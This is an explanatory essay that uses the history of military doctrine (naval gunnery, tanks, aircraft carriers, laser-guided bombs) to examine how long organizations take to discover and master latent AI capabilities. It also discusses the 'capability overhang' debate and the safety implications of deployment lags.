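# How fast organizations learn to use latent AI capabilities: what the history of military doctrine shows

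## What is a latent AI capability, and how is the delay before its use measured?

A latent capability is something an existing technology could do but that nobody yet uses it for. AI models have latent capabilities because developers train them on very broad material and cannot test every possible use. Users keep discovering new uses for months or years after release. Similarly, armed forces have repeatedly owned a weapon long before they learned to fight with it, and historians can often date each step because armies and navies keep records.

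Naval gunnery in the 1890s is a good example. On a rolling ship, the gunner set the barrel to the angle for the estimated range, looked along open sights, and waited for the roll to bring the target into line. Pressing the firing button took a moment, so he had to decide to fire while the sights were still off the target. In 1898 Percy Scott, captain of the British cruiser HMS *Scylla*, noticed that one gunner shot better than the rest in heavy weather. The man was unconsciously turning his elevating wheel back and forth to cancel part of the roll. Scott changed the gearing so that every gunner could do this quickly, remounted the telescope sights so that the recoil no longer drove them into the gunner's eye, and set up a small moving target for daily practice.

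The historian Morison (1950) gives the results of this method, which gunners called continuous-aim firing, in *A Case Study of Innovation*. In 1899 five American ships using the old method each fired for five minutes at a hulk 1,600 yards away, and together they hit its sails twice. Six years later one naval gunner hit a target 75 feet by 25 fifteen times in one minute at the same range.

Scott invented none of the main parts. Ships had carried rifled guns with elevating gear for at least forty years, and the American officer Bradley Fiske had already taken a telescope sight to sea. Scott added new gearing, a better mounting and a lot of drill. Elicitation and scaffolding are close AI counterparts to the gearing. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability through instructions, tools, extra computing time or light further training. *Scaffolding* is software around a model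 that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. For both guns and models, where modification ends and a new capability begins is a matter of judgment.

The drill is part of *doctrine*, the shared account of how an armed force fights that it teaches its members. Doctrine guides the force's training and organization. A method used by one captain is not doctrine until the navy teaches it.

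### Four dates and three intervals

The delay has three parts, measured between four dates. *Discovery lag* runs from when a capability first exists to when someone shows that it works. *Learning lag* runs from that demonstration to when the first organization uses the capability effectively. *Spread* runs from then until most rivals also use it effectively. Use is effective when it changes results at scale; owning, testing or demonstrating a tool does not count.

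| Date | Continuous-aim firing | Interval ending at this date |
|---|---|---|
| The technology could do it | 1892: a telescope sight is at sea alongside rifled guns and elevating gear | |
| Someone shows that it works | 1898: Scott refits the guns of HMS *Scylla* | Discovery lag: about 6 years |
| One organization uses it effectively | By 1905: the Royal Navy's gunnery improves across the fleet | Learning lag: up to 7 years |
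| Most rivals do | No firm date | Spread: unknown |

The 1905 entry is based on an Admiralty circular of January 1906, which praised the previous year's gunnery and gave much of the credit to better training. The method's spread to other navies is harder to date. The American lieutenant William Sims learned it from Scott in 1900 and took charge of his own navy's target practice late in 1902. The modern introduction to Scott's *Fifty Years in the Royal Navy* credits him with influencing the German Navy too, but that doesn't establish when the German Navy adopted his method.

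Almost every entry in the table is debatable, including the first. Morison says the telescope sight had been aboard ships for at least eight years when Scott took it up, but he also says it first went to sea in 1892, which makes six. The choice of start and end points makes a larger difference. The delay is at least 47 years if measured from the rifled gun to the point when the whole fleet shot well, but one year if measured from Scott's refit to *Scylla*'s own record scores. According to Naval Gazing's *Fire Control Part 1* (2017), a post on a naval history blog, the ship's yearly gunnery score rose sixfold in 1899, although the method worked only on guns up to about 9.2 inches because crews could not move heavier barrels fast enough. Both figures are valid, but they measure different delays, and a forecaster who applies either to AI needs to know which.

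In an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1909), Fiske argued that modern gunnery began aboard USS *Yorktown* in Alaska on September 12, 1892, when he fired five shots with his telescope sight and the worst passed within ten feet of the target's center. He still let the ship's roll bring the cross wires onto the target, so he had proved the sight but not Scott's method. If the sight itself is the capability, the demonstration moves to 1892, which shortens the discovery lag to about a year and lengthens the learning lag to about thirteen. The choice of date affects the remedy, because more experiments can shorten a discovery lag, while a learning lag calls for changes in training and organization.

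### Bought, tried or relied on

"Adopted" can mean that an organization bought a tool, that somebody there tried it, or that the work now depends on it. These can happen months apart, as they did with Fiske's sight. The navy's ordnance bureau sent it to the *Yorktown* for trial, and Fiske later found it aboard, still in its box. He remembered finding it about a year later, but the dates in his own account allow seven months at most. In a trial in early 1892, a few shots all fell about 400 yards short, and the captain reported that the sight was "of no value on board ship." Fiske thought that he had failed to set the zero correctly. The good shooting that September was done with the same sight, unaltered. The failed trial had shown only that nobody had yet set the sight up properly. Likewise, when someone tests an AI model and finds no capability, the reason may be that they haven't set the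 model up properly.

The US Navy began issuing telescope sights to its ships in 1894. Yet when Sims wrote his reports from the China Station after 1900, he described the few sights aboard American ships as useless, because the cross wires were so thick that they covered the target and the recoil still threw the eyepiece at the gunner's eye. By a count of sights issued, the navy had adopted the telescope years earlier, even though hardly any of its gunners were aiming with one.

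*Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a study for the research institute RAND, argues that buying hardware does not by itself make a force better at fighting. Many states run into trouble with command, tactics, training or support. A force with these problems lacks *organizational capital*, the ability to change its structure, training and careers to suit a new way of working.

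Figures on AI adoption mix the same meanings. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) counts a firm as an adopter when its job advertisements mention generative AI. This measures the firm's intentions and may miss existing staff who use the tools without telling anyone. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) draws on usage records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies, which are much closer to actual work. It found that firms and workers with access to the same system used it very differently. But the records leave out personal accounts, rival products and software that firms build for themselves, and they do not show whether a firm's output changed.

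Measuring the delay also requires choosing an end point. Everett Rogers, whose theory of how innovations spread underlies much of this research, divided adoption into five stages: knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), which applies that theory to AI in companies, places most failures in the last two stages. If a survey counts adoption as successful once managers have decided to use AI, its count will therefore include many efforts that later fail.

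Different start dates also make delays hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, reports that AI coding assistants reach widespread use among software developers one to four years after release, while diagnostic systems in health care often need three to five more years after they match human accuracy in research. The first delay is measured from a product's release, but the second is measured from a research result and includes regulatory approval. The two figures therefore can't establish that hospitals are slower to learn than programmers, although they may well be.

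### What counts as a military innovation

A *military innovation* is, broadly, a major change in how an armed force fights, with or without new equipment. Scholars have never agreed on a more exact definition. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck reviewed dozens of studies for a March 2022 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* and found little agreement. Scholars differ over how large the change has to be, what role technology plays in it, and whether it has to succeed, so one scholar may count a change as an innovation while another considers it only an adaptation.

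Horowitz and Pindyck, as reported in The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022), propose a broad definition of innovation as a change in the way a military community fights that is "designed to increase" the power it can bring to bear. Because the change only has to be designed to increase power, a force can innovate and still lose. This makes the definition useful for measuring delays. A sample made up only of successes leaves out every force that gave up or was still learning when the war ended, so its average delay is too short.

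Their example is the aircraft carrier. Britain had the first, HMS *Furious*, in 1917. Navies spent the years between the world wars working out how to use aircraft at sea. In the United States, it took exercises, war games and persistent naval aviators before the navy treated the carrier as a floating airfield rather than a lookout for battleships. The American and Japanese navies then got far more use from carriers than the British did, so the inventor of a technology is not always the first to use it effectively. The definition also covers mass conscription in revolutionary France, which involved no new machine and so has no obvious date from which to measure the delay.

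Research on more recent wars shows why the date of effective use has to come from results. An improvised fix or a new manual is only a clue that an army is learning. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, reviews a large body of research on Iraq and Afghanistan in which soldiers solved problems on the spot without their army learning anything permanent. Sergio Catignani's study of the British army suggests that good improvisation in the field may even reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. Norwegian research that Griffin cites found doctrinal change that had little to do with fighting better, though it served other purposes.

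### "Capability overhang" and its critics

*Capability overhang* is the gap between what AI systems can do and what people and organizations do with them. AI researchers were already using the phrase when OpenAI built a public campaign around it in January 2026 and, within four days, defined it in three different ways. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how a typical customer uses them. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's program for governments, defines it in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) as the gap between those who are taking advantage of the tools and everybody else.

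These are different quantities, since a firm can use a model heavily and get little value from it. The campaign's central figure is that heavy users draw on seven times as much of the models' reasoning as typical users. This fits Osborne's meaning best because it compares users with other users. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the figure is an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the most the tools can do. If every customer used a model equally little, the measure would show no overhang, even if the model were very capable.

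OpenAI supports its case with the history of *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and deliver their full benefits only after other things change around them. On that view, light use is to be expected at this stage. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans instead called the company's talk of a "capability gap" a way to avoid admitting a lack of product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people want in the form on sale. Most people who know how to use ChatGPT had not made it a daily habit, and Evans doubted that a better model would necessarily change that. His objection could be extended to say that the phrase lets a seller blame customers for weak demand. OpenAI does have something to sell here, since it offers governments training programs and partnerships in the same report.

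Evans is right that light use proves nothing about latent capability. People may leave a tool alone because they have not found out what it can do, or because it can do nothing they need. Only a demonstration, like the one Scott's gunners gave with the naval gun, can show which is true. But Evans also suspects that the chatbot may be the wrong product for many uses, and expects much of the value to come from things that other people have yet to build on top of the models. That is also a claim about latent capability, though what is missing is the sellers' products rather than the users' knowledge.

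### Why the delay matters for safety

*Deployed risk* is the harm that AI could do as people use it now, as opposed to the harm its abilities would allow. While a dangerous ability is undiscovered, or known but unmastered, deployed risk stays low and the record of incidents looks reassuring, even though the ability exists. In the Spanish-American War of 1898, by Morison's figures, 121 of 9,500 shots hit, at close ranges. An observer who judged the danger of a warship from that record would have been right at the time, but would have greatly underestimated the danger by 1905, and no new kind of gun would have appeared to alert them to the change.

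The worry is greatest where the delay could be shortened by a *trigger*, an event such as a war, a public demonstration or a new product that makes many organizations adopt faster at once. The risk from AI in use could then rise without any new model, and a safety rule that applies only when a developer releases a model would not cover the increase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree over whether the gap between capability and deployment will close quickly. It warns that rules written for fast deployment may be premature, while rules that assume slow adoption may fail to manage the risks.

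A delay also gives defenders time, but this helps them less during a discovery lag, when nobody knows what to prepare for. By the time a learning lag begins, someone has shown that the capability works, and others can prepare unless the discoverer keeps it secret.

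## How long did armed forces take to master new weapons in peacetime?

A navy needed little beyond new gearing and daily drill to adopt continuous-aim firing, because one gun crew could use it without any other ship changing what it did. Armed forces had to do more to use tanks, aircraft carriers and guided bombs well. An army that wants its tanks to break through a front must also change how its infantry, artillery and supplies move. An air force that wants to destroy a target with one or two bombs must first know exactly where to aim them. All three weapons took more than a decade to go from a convincing demonstration to effective use, although armed forces spent part of that time waiting for better equipment.

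Armed forces spent much of the remaining time working out what to teach. The historian and Air Force reservist Holley (2004), in *Technology and Military Doctrine*, explains that staff officers write doctrine from reports of combat. If there has been no combat, they use tests and exercises, and they go beyond experience only when they have to, as with nuclear weapons. Tens of thousands of people may help pass that experience up to them. Holley saw this process fail when, as an aerial gunnery instructor in early 1943, he learned from the military's own researchers that what he was teaching was wrong. In 1978 he looked for written guidance from the US Army's doctrine agencies on how they turned reports into doctrine, and found very little.

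A peacetime force with a new weapon therefore has few reports to work from. It must gain experience through exercises or rely on lessons from the last war.

### The tank, 1916 to 1940

The British army first sent tanks into battle on the Somme on September 15, 1916, using a few dozen that moved at walking pace. The first convincing trial came at Cambrai on November 20, 1917. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, describes it as Britain's first large-scale attempt to break the German lines with massed tanks. In one day the attackers advanced about as far as the offensive at Passchendaele had in more than three months. But by evening some 180 tanks were out of action, most broken down or stuck, and a German counterattack ten days later retook much of the ground.

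Britain and its allies did much better at Amiens in August 1918, when they combined tanks with infantry, artillery and aircraft. If the capability is breaking into a trench line, the learning lag was only about nine months. But the British began that battle with more than 400 fighting tanks, and by the fifth day only a handful still ran. No tank of 1918 could have done what massed German tanks did in 1940, when they broke through a front and kept going for 150 miles or more, faster than the defenders could respond.

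Britain nearly worked out the method first. In 1927 the army assembled an experimental force of tanks, motorized infantry and artillery on Salisbury Plain, but it broke up the force by the end of 1928. In 1929 it published a booklet on how armored formations might fight, and in 1931 one commander maneuvered a whole brigade of tanks using radio. Still, the army did not form an armored division until the late 1930s.

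France had more tanks than any other country when the First World War ended, and its doctrine also included them, mainly as support for infantry. French manuals described a methodical battle in which senior commanders moved troops, tanks and guns forward in timed stages. French officers had based this doctrine on their study of the battles of 1918, much as Holley recommends, and careful timing had worked in those battles. The army created some light mechanized divisions in the 1930s but formed its first heavy armored divisions only in January 1940.

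Germany had the least equipment. The Treaty of Versailles banned it from having tanks, so its army exercised with dummies mounted on cars, read about the British trials, and trained crews at a secret school in the Soviet Union from 1929 to 1933. In 1935 it formed its first three panzer, or armored, divisions. Each combined tanks with infantry, artillery and engineers in vehicles that could keep up, while most of the army still walked. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, identifies this separation of tank units from foot soldiers as the organizational change that accompanied the new, faster way of fighting.

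When Germany attacked in May 1940, France and Britain together had more tanks. Many French tanks also had thicker armor and better guns, while more than half of the German ones were light tanks with nothing heavier than a 20-millimeter cannon. But German crews could work together more easily. Nearly all their tanks had radios, which many French tanks lacked, and in most French tanks the commander also had to load and fire the gun. France had also spread much of its armor among infantry units. The German armored divisions crossed the Meuse within four days and reached the English Channel a week later. Doctrine was only part of the reason for their success, because the French high command had also sent its best mobile troops into Belgium, away from the breakthrough.

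Twenty-three years passed between the Battle of Cambrai in 1917 and the fall of France in 1940. For roughly the first 14, equipment was the main limit, because tanks lacked the range, reliability and radios for a deep advance. By 1931 the main components existed, though not in large numbers. That leaves about nine years in which learning mattered most, although Germany spent several of them first barred by treaty from having tanks and then building them.

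### The aircraft carrier, 1918 to 1942

Eugene Ely, a civilian pilot, took off from an American cruiser in November 1910 and two months later landed on another, according to NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command. Britain completed HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with an unbroken flight deck, in September 1918. The US Navy did not finish converting a coal ship into its first carrier, USS *Langley*, until March 1922, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Post-War*.

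American officers had ideas by then about what carriers were for. By 1917, Henry Mustin, who ran the navy's flight school, had described carrier aircraft as a force for striking ships and land targets. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) traces how the navy tested such ideas when it had almost no carriers. In the early 1920s, officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, simulated carrier battles in war games. The Bureau of Aeronautics, the navy's aviation office, supplied data from real aircraft to keep the rules realistic.

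The games suggested that carriers would fight differently from battleships, which fire continuously. A carrier strikes in pulses because its planes have to fly out, return and rearm, so the first large strike may decide the battle. Players learned to launch as many planes as possible, strike first, and aim for the enemy's carriers.

Captain Joseph Reeves, who headed the college's tactics department, got to test his ideas at sea in 1925, when Admiral William Moffett, the head of the Bureau of Aeronautics, arranged for him to use *Langley*. The main obstacle was the deck, where a plane that missed the arresting wires could hit anything parked ahead of it. The crew therefore had to clear each plane away before the next could land. Reeves had a barrier put up across the deck to stop runaway planes, so his crews could park aircraft in front of it while others landed behind. He and the ship's second-in-command,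 John Towers, also divided the deck crew into teams with one job each and gave each team its own shirt color: green for unhooking planes, blue for pushing them forward, and purple for fueling them (Naval Gazing, 2025).

*Langley* had been carrying little more than a dozen planes. With the new methods it could operate 34, according to *Aircraft Carriers and Naval Aircraft*, though it was still a converted coal ship with a speed of only 15 knots. The navy counted it as an operational unit by 1926. The learning took about a year, and the extra capability came almost entirely from changes in how people worked.

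The fleet took much longer to agree on what carriers should do. The navy tested ideas from the war games in large yearly exercises called Fleet Problems, and fed the results back into the games and into ship design. In the 1929 exercise the carrier *Saratoga* made a mock attack on the Panama Canal and achieved complete surprise. In 1932 the *Lexington* made a mock air attack on Pearl Harbor. But *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) says that official reports dwelt on what had gone wrong, and as late as 1939 guidance from Admiral Ernest King warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. By September 1937 the Naval War College had given students a pamphlet to keep, *The Employment of Aviation in Naval Warfare* (1937), so it was teaching naval aviation before the fleet had reached agreement.

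Jones describes official doctrine as lagging behind the aircraft, but Van Tol's evidence makes doctrine's caution look more reasonable. In the 1920s, no bomb that a carrier plane could lift would sink a battleship. Torpedoes could, but a pilot had to fly so low and straight to drop one that attacking a well-armed ship was close to suicidal. The surprise attack on the Panama Canal in an exercise had shown that carrier planes could reach a target, but umpires had to judge the damage. Suitable dive bombers reached the fleet in useful numbers only in the second half of the 1930s.

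The navy missed some chances to learn. After the exercises of 1929 to 1931, it did little work on how several carriers should fight together. Naval treaties limited the number of ships, but Newport could have studied the problem in war games without any. Van Tol finds no record that it did so in the 1930s, which he calls puzzling because Reeves commanded the fleet in the middle of that decade.

Britain had started with a clear lead in carrier aviation. In 1918, however, the government moved the navy's aircraft and most of its experienced airmen into the new Royal Air Force, where officers advanced by supporting strategic bombing. According to van Tol, the air force consistently opposed larger air groups on carriers. The Royal Navy also lacked the money to replace its early carriers, so it drew its lessons from ships that could operate few planes. Its officers firmly believed that the role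 of aircraft was to find the enemy fleet and direct gunfire onto it. Some British choices made sense for British conditions. For example, the navy gave its later carriers armored decks because it expected to meet land-based bombers in the Mediterranean. And 21 biplanes from a single British carrier put three Italian battleships out of action in Taranto harbor in November 1940.

Japan was the first to use massed carriers effectively, sending six against Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Jones credits it with better aircraft, more experienced pilots and more refined doctrine than the US Navy had at the time. Owen Daniels's *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* contrasts American experiments with a Japanese navy that failed to develop senior officers with aviation experience, and whose Admiral Yamamoto had little confidence in its war games. If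 Daniels is right, these weaknesses did not stop Japan from using massed carriers first, though they may help explain why it later fell behind. The Americans won decisively at Midway in June 1942 even though their squadrons coordinated badly, and their system for using many carriers together matured only in 1943 and 1944, through wartime learning.

Pearl Harbor came about 13 years after *Saratoga*'s surprise attack. Weak bombs and aircraft were the main limit for about the first eight of those years, so about five years of the delay can be attributed to learning.

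### Laser-guided bombs, 1965 to 1991

A laser-guided bomb is an ordinary bomb with movable fins and a sensor in its nose. The sensor steers the bomb toward the spot where a laser is reflecting off the target. The first working laser was built in 1960. By 1965, engineers at the US Army's Missile Command had a pulsed laser and a detector that could find its spot from a distance. The Air Force ordered prototypes from two companies that year and chose the one from Texas Instruments. Because it was cheap, the Air Force could run more test drops, and the bomb's accuracy improved with each one.

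Pilots tried the bombs in combat over North Vietnam from May to August 1968. By Watts's account, more than half of the 76 they dropped were direct hits. When pilots dive-bombed heavily defended targets there with ordinary bombs, only half landed within 500 feet. In 1969 the Air Force dropped 1,601 of the 2,000-pound version, and 61 percent hit directly. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Target Designators and Precision Guided Munitions* puts the direct-hit rate for all laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia at almost half, with most of the others landing within 25 feet.

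In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) lists laser-guided bombs among weapons that worked long before they were widely used, and blames the delay on long testing cycles, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine. Long testing cycles don't fit the laser-guided bomb well, because it went from prototype contract to combat in under three years and the long delay came afterward.

The attacks on the Thanh Hoa Bridge show how effective laser-guided bombs could be. Between 1965 and 1968, American forces flew some 870 sorties against the bridge and lost eleven planes without bringing down a span. On May 13, 1972, fourteen fighters attacked with 24 laser-guided and 48 ordinary bombs and knocked one end of the bridge off its support. Trains could not cross for the rest of the year, although the North Vietnamese soon had trucks moving again. Even so, Watts estimates that laser-guided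 bombs made up no more than a third of one percent of the eight million tons that US aircraft dropped in the war.

One reason was a shortage of equipment for aiming laser-guided bombs. At first, a second aircraft had to circle the target for about half a minute with a laser pointed out of its cockpit, which was too dangerous near Hanoi. In 1972 the Air Force received pods that let a crew keep the laser on the target while maneuvering, but it had only six and soon lost two. The bombs also needed clear air. General John Vogt had relied on them as air commander in Vietnam, but in 1975, as commander of US air forces in Europe, he judged that "lasers simply aren't the answer" there, because darkness or very bad weather prevailed for nine months of the year.

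Vogt was right about the weather, but the Air Force did little to get around it. It kept improving the bombs through the 1970s and 1980s while trusting more in the F-16, a fighter whose computer dropped ordinary bombs very accurately in training. Those results were misleading because the pilots released from low altitude. Watts calculates that an aiming error that makes a bomb miss by 25 feet when released from 3,500 feet makes it miss by 127 feet from 18,000 feet, a common release height over Iraq in 1991. In the late 1980s both the Air Force and the Navy successfully tested cheap guidance kits that did not need clear air, but ignored them until after the Gulf War.

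By 1991, aircraft, intelligence and planning had all changed. More than a hundred aircraft could now find targets at night with infrared sensors and keep a laser on them automatically. Some were F-117s, which Iraqi radar had trouble detecting, and attacks on Iraq's air defenses let the others fly above most antiaircraft fire. Planners faced tens of thousands of possible aiming points and needed precise intelligence about each target, since a guided bomb is wasted without it. They also needed to know quickly which targets they had already destroyed. Both the Air Force and the Navy went into the war expecting unguided bombs to do most of the damage, but a small group of officers under the air commander built the campaign around guided weapons.

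Even then, laser-guided bombs were only 4.3 percent of the munitions used, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But Watts, who led the official survey's work on the results of the bombing, reports that guided weapons caused most of the visible damage recorded in the target files. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calculated that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs, rather than the single bomb advertised. In 1996 it had also urged the Pentagon to reconsider its growing reliance on guided weapons.

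So 1991 is a defensible date for effective use, but not the only one. In 1993 Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military competition, compared the Gulf War to Cambrai, a first trial of new methods. In his view, the learning lag had barely begun. The Air Force committed itself to guided weapons after the war, and US aircraft dropped far fewer unguided bombs in later campaigns. The Navy took longer. In the first months of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, about half of the laser-guided bombs that Navy aircraft dropped on air defense targets missed, partly because crews had trained little with them.

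The Gulf War came 23 years after the 1968 trial. Sensors for bombing at night began to reach squadrons in the early 1980s, so a lack of equipment can explain at most about the first 12 of those years. Even 12 is a generous estimate, because the Air Force could have bought more than six pods.

Other countries acquired the bombs faster than they learned to run a campaign with them. British and Saudi aircraft already carried them in 1991. *Who Gets Smart?* (Kahn and Horowitz, 2023), which tracked such weapons from 1960 to 2017, found that countries facing security threats were more likely to acquire them, and that wealth also mattered. But the full system also includes sensors, communications and navigation satellites. *Weapons*, an essay on the spread of precision strike, puts the American battlefield advantage at about twenty years, and The National Interest's *Precision Strike* still described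 long-range precision strike outside the United States as nascent. Watts finds that rivals copied German armored warfare much more easily.

### The delays compared

| | Tank | Aircraft carrier | Laser-guided bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Deep breakthrough by massed tanks | Massed air strikes from carriers | Air campaign built around guided bombs |
| The technology could do it | 1916, in crude form | 1918, in crude form | 1965 |
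| Someone shows that it works | 1917: Cambrai | 1929: mock attack on the Panama Canal | 1968: combat trial |
| One organization uses it effectively | 1940: Germany | 1941: Japan | 1991: US Air Force |
| Most rivals do | About 1942–44 | About 1942–44 | Not within 20 years |
| Discovery lag | 1 year | About 10 years | 3 years |
| Learning lag | About 23 years | About 13 years | About 23 years |
| Part of the learning lag when equipment was the main limit (rough estimate) | 14 years | 8 years | Up to 12 years |
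| Spread | 2–4 years, in wartime | 1–3 years, in wartime | More than 20 years |

Learning took longer than discovery in every case. If we exclude the years when equipment was the main limit, the learning lags shrink to roughly five to eleven years, close to the seven the Royal Navy needed for continuous-aim firing. This subtraction is crude because forces also learn while they wait for better equipment. The US Navy worked out how to run a flight deck with planes that could not sink a battleship. If it had waited for better planes before starting, it would have needed longer once they arrived.

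Countries with similar equipment differed widely in how well they used it. The country that invented the tank was not the first to use it effectively on a large scale, and the same was true of the carrier. France had better tanks than Germany but achieved less with them. A forecast based on who invented the weapon or who had the better equipment would therefore have been wrong.

The dates of effective use all fall in wars, because only a war shows whether a force has mastered a weapon. The US Air Force might have been able to fight a campaign like that of 1991 several years earlier, in which case its learning lag was shorter than the table shows.

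A more serious problem is that historians study tanks, carriers and guided bombs because they changed warfare after a long struggle, while quick adoptions attract less attention. American submariners, for example, began turning to guided torpedoes before the Second World War had ended, because an unguided torpedo had little chance of hitting a submerged submarine. Hone and Friedman point out in *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier* that the US Navy quickly adopted the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and an optical landing aid, all of which Britain invented after 1945. Adding such cases would shorten the average considerably. The research also has a common sponsor. Van Tol's article draws on a study for Marshall's office, and Marshall encouraged Watts's work, though he insisted that Watts look beyond the well-known examples.

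One of those less famous cases is the Shillelagh, a guided missile that the US Army developed in the 1960s to replace ordinary tank shells. In the late 1970s the Soviet General Staff rated the American tank that carried it above every other tank in either army. But the Army dropped the missile and improved its ordinary shells instead, and in 1991 those shells destroyed Iraqi tanks at ranges of 3,000 meters or more. An observer in the late 1970s could easily have mistaken the Army's lack of enthusiasm for another case of slow learning. Some capabilities stay unused because something else does the job better, and a table of only eventual successes omits them.

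## Why did armed forces leave usable technology idle?

Armed forces took years to master tanks, aircraft carriers and guided bombs, even once they had suitable equipment. These weapons were worth using, unlike the Shillelagh missile. Griffin recounts that Adam Grissom surveyed the research on such delays in 2006 and sorted it into four schools, which stress relations between civilians and officers, rivalry between the armed services, rivalry within a single service, and culture. Because the schools identify different obstacles, they imply different lengths of delay.

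### Four explanations

Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces usually change how they fight only when a foreign threat alarms political leaders enough to make them step in. Politicians cannot redesign an army themselves, so they rely on *mavericks*, officers with unconventional ideas who will work with civilians against the wishes of their own service. In one of his main cases, British air defense, the Royal Air Force wanted bombers, but at the end of 1937 a civilian minister, Thomas Inskip, persuaded the government to put fighters first. On Posen's theory, a capability can sit idle for as long as a country feels safe, then come into use within a few years once the country feels threatened.

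Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) argues that the decisive struggle over change takes place inside the service. Rosen doubts that mavericks achieve much, because their colleagues ignore them. In his view, peacetime change requires respected senior officers with a new theory of how to win, who create a promotion path for junior officers who practice it. The standard example is the US Navy, where Admiral Moffett made flying a career and a 1926 law reserved command of carriers for qualified aviators.

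The service then has to wait for those juniors to rise, which can take twenty years or more. According to *Contemporary American Military Innovation* (Haelig, 2017), Rosen expects war to shorten the wait because casualties open up senior posts and combat quickly shows what works. The US Navy also shortened the wait in peacetime by teaching older officers to fly. Ernest King, later an admiral, qualified as a pilot in 1927 at 48.

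Scholars of rivalry between services expect faster change where two services can claim the same mission. After the US Army began developing its own attack helicopter in the 1960s, the Air Force, which had neglected close support of ground troops, built the A-10 attack plane. Haelig adds that a service has more trouble blocking another service than a powerful branch has blocking a weaker one within its own service. But rivalry can also speed the adoption of bad ideas. In the 1950s, when the US Army was losing money and prestige to the Air Force, it reorganized its divisions to fight on a nuclear battlefield, then gave up the new design within about six years.

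The cultural school looks at what officers take for granted. Its best-known case is the French army between the wars, which Elizabeth Kier studied in *Imagining War* (1997). In 1928 France cut military service to one year. French officers believed that such briefly trained conscripts could only fight defensively and under tight control, so they settled on a doctrine called the methodical battle. Kier argues that this belief, rather than anything about the conscripts, ruled out other choices. The school therefore expects a force to adopt quickly what fits its beliefs and to resist everything else until those beliefs change. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff name three possible causes of such a change: senior leaders, an outside shock, or the example of other armed forces.

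Culture may also affect discovery and learning differently. Griffin praises Dima Adamsky's comparison of how three countries responded to precision weapons and the information technology behind them. The United States developed the technology. Soviet officers, who were least able to match it, were the first to recognize that it would change warfare. Israel was the first to use it, but only for narrow battlefield purposes. A country can therefore be the first to invent or use a capability without being the first to understand what it is for.

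### Change from below

All four schools mostly describe change that starts at the top. Grissom's main complaint was that researchers had neglected change that starts with soldiers in the field. With Germany's 88-millimeter gun, for example, crews proved the value of a latent capability that experts at headquarters had rejected. German engineers began designing the gun in 1928 to shoot down aircraft. Crews used it against tanks during the Spanish Civil War, but a 1937 army review rejected it for antitank use. In 1940 and 1941, German troops met tanks that their ordinary antitank guns could not stop, so they used the 88 again. It became one of the most feared antitank weapons of the war.

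Researchers have since filled much of the gap, helped by the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and by armies that let scholars study them. Nina Kollars shows that fixes made in the field do not always last once the problem has passed. Her example is the gun trucks that American soldiers improvised by adding armor and weapons to supply vehicles. Practice has also lagged behind the research. *Tactical Innovation in the Military* (Greco 2025) finds that most American effort still goes into innovation at the level of whole services or above.

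Lopez argues in *Innovating in War* that existing theories are better at explaining why a force decides to adopt an innovation than whether it carries out that decision. This gap matters because much of the learning lag comes after the decision to adopt. Lopez proposes that adoption in wartime often depends on a special-purpose unit that leads the rest of the force.

### Adoption-capacity theory

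The four schools mostly focus on what makes a force want to change, while Michael Horowitz's *adoption-capacity theory* focuses on what an innovation requires and which forces can meet those requirements. Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a force needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the organizational capital to change its recruiting, training and operations, and that money cannot make up for a lack of organizational capital.

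The financial demand depends on the cost of each unit and on whether the technology has civilian buyers. Horowitz's later article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), uses railroads as an example. Nineteenth-century businesses built dense rail networks to ship goods, so it was hard for any army to keep a lead. Stealth technology, by contrast, is expensive and has no civilian market, so few countries can copy it.

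An innovation requires the most organizational change when it alters what a force sees as its main task, or threatens the status of its leading group, such as fighter pilots in an air force. European armies all gained access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together, and the others then had to reorganize to catch up.

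Horowitz uses three signs to judge how much organizational capital a force has. The first is how broadly the force defines its task in its internal documents. The US Marines, for instance, define theirs more broadly than the US Army does. The second is the share of its budget that goes to experiments. The third is its age, measured by how long it has gone without a defeat in a major war or the overthrow of its government. Horowitz expects older organizations to be more rigid.

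High and low demands combine in four ways:

| Money needed | Organizational change needed | Predicted speed and spread | Who benefits | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slowest; few adopt, and the first user keeps a long lead | Rich forces that can also reorganize | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Slow, and mostly limited to those who can pay; faster if costs fall | Rich, established powers | Nuclear weapons |
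| Low | High | Slow and uneven; many can afford it but few can reorganize | Younger, more flexible organizations | Suicide terrorism |
| Low | Low | Fastest; most rivals adopt, and the first user's lead is short | Nobody for long | None |

The last row follows from the theory, but Horowitz's book has no case that tests it. The book's remaining case, the battleship, falls in the middle of both scales. The theory also predicts only an order, not a number of years.

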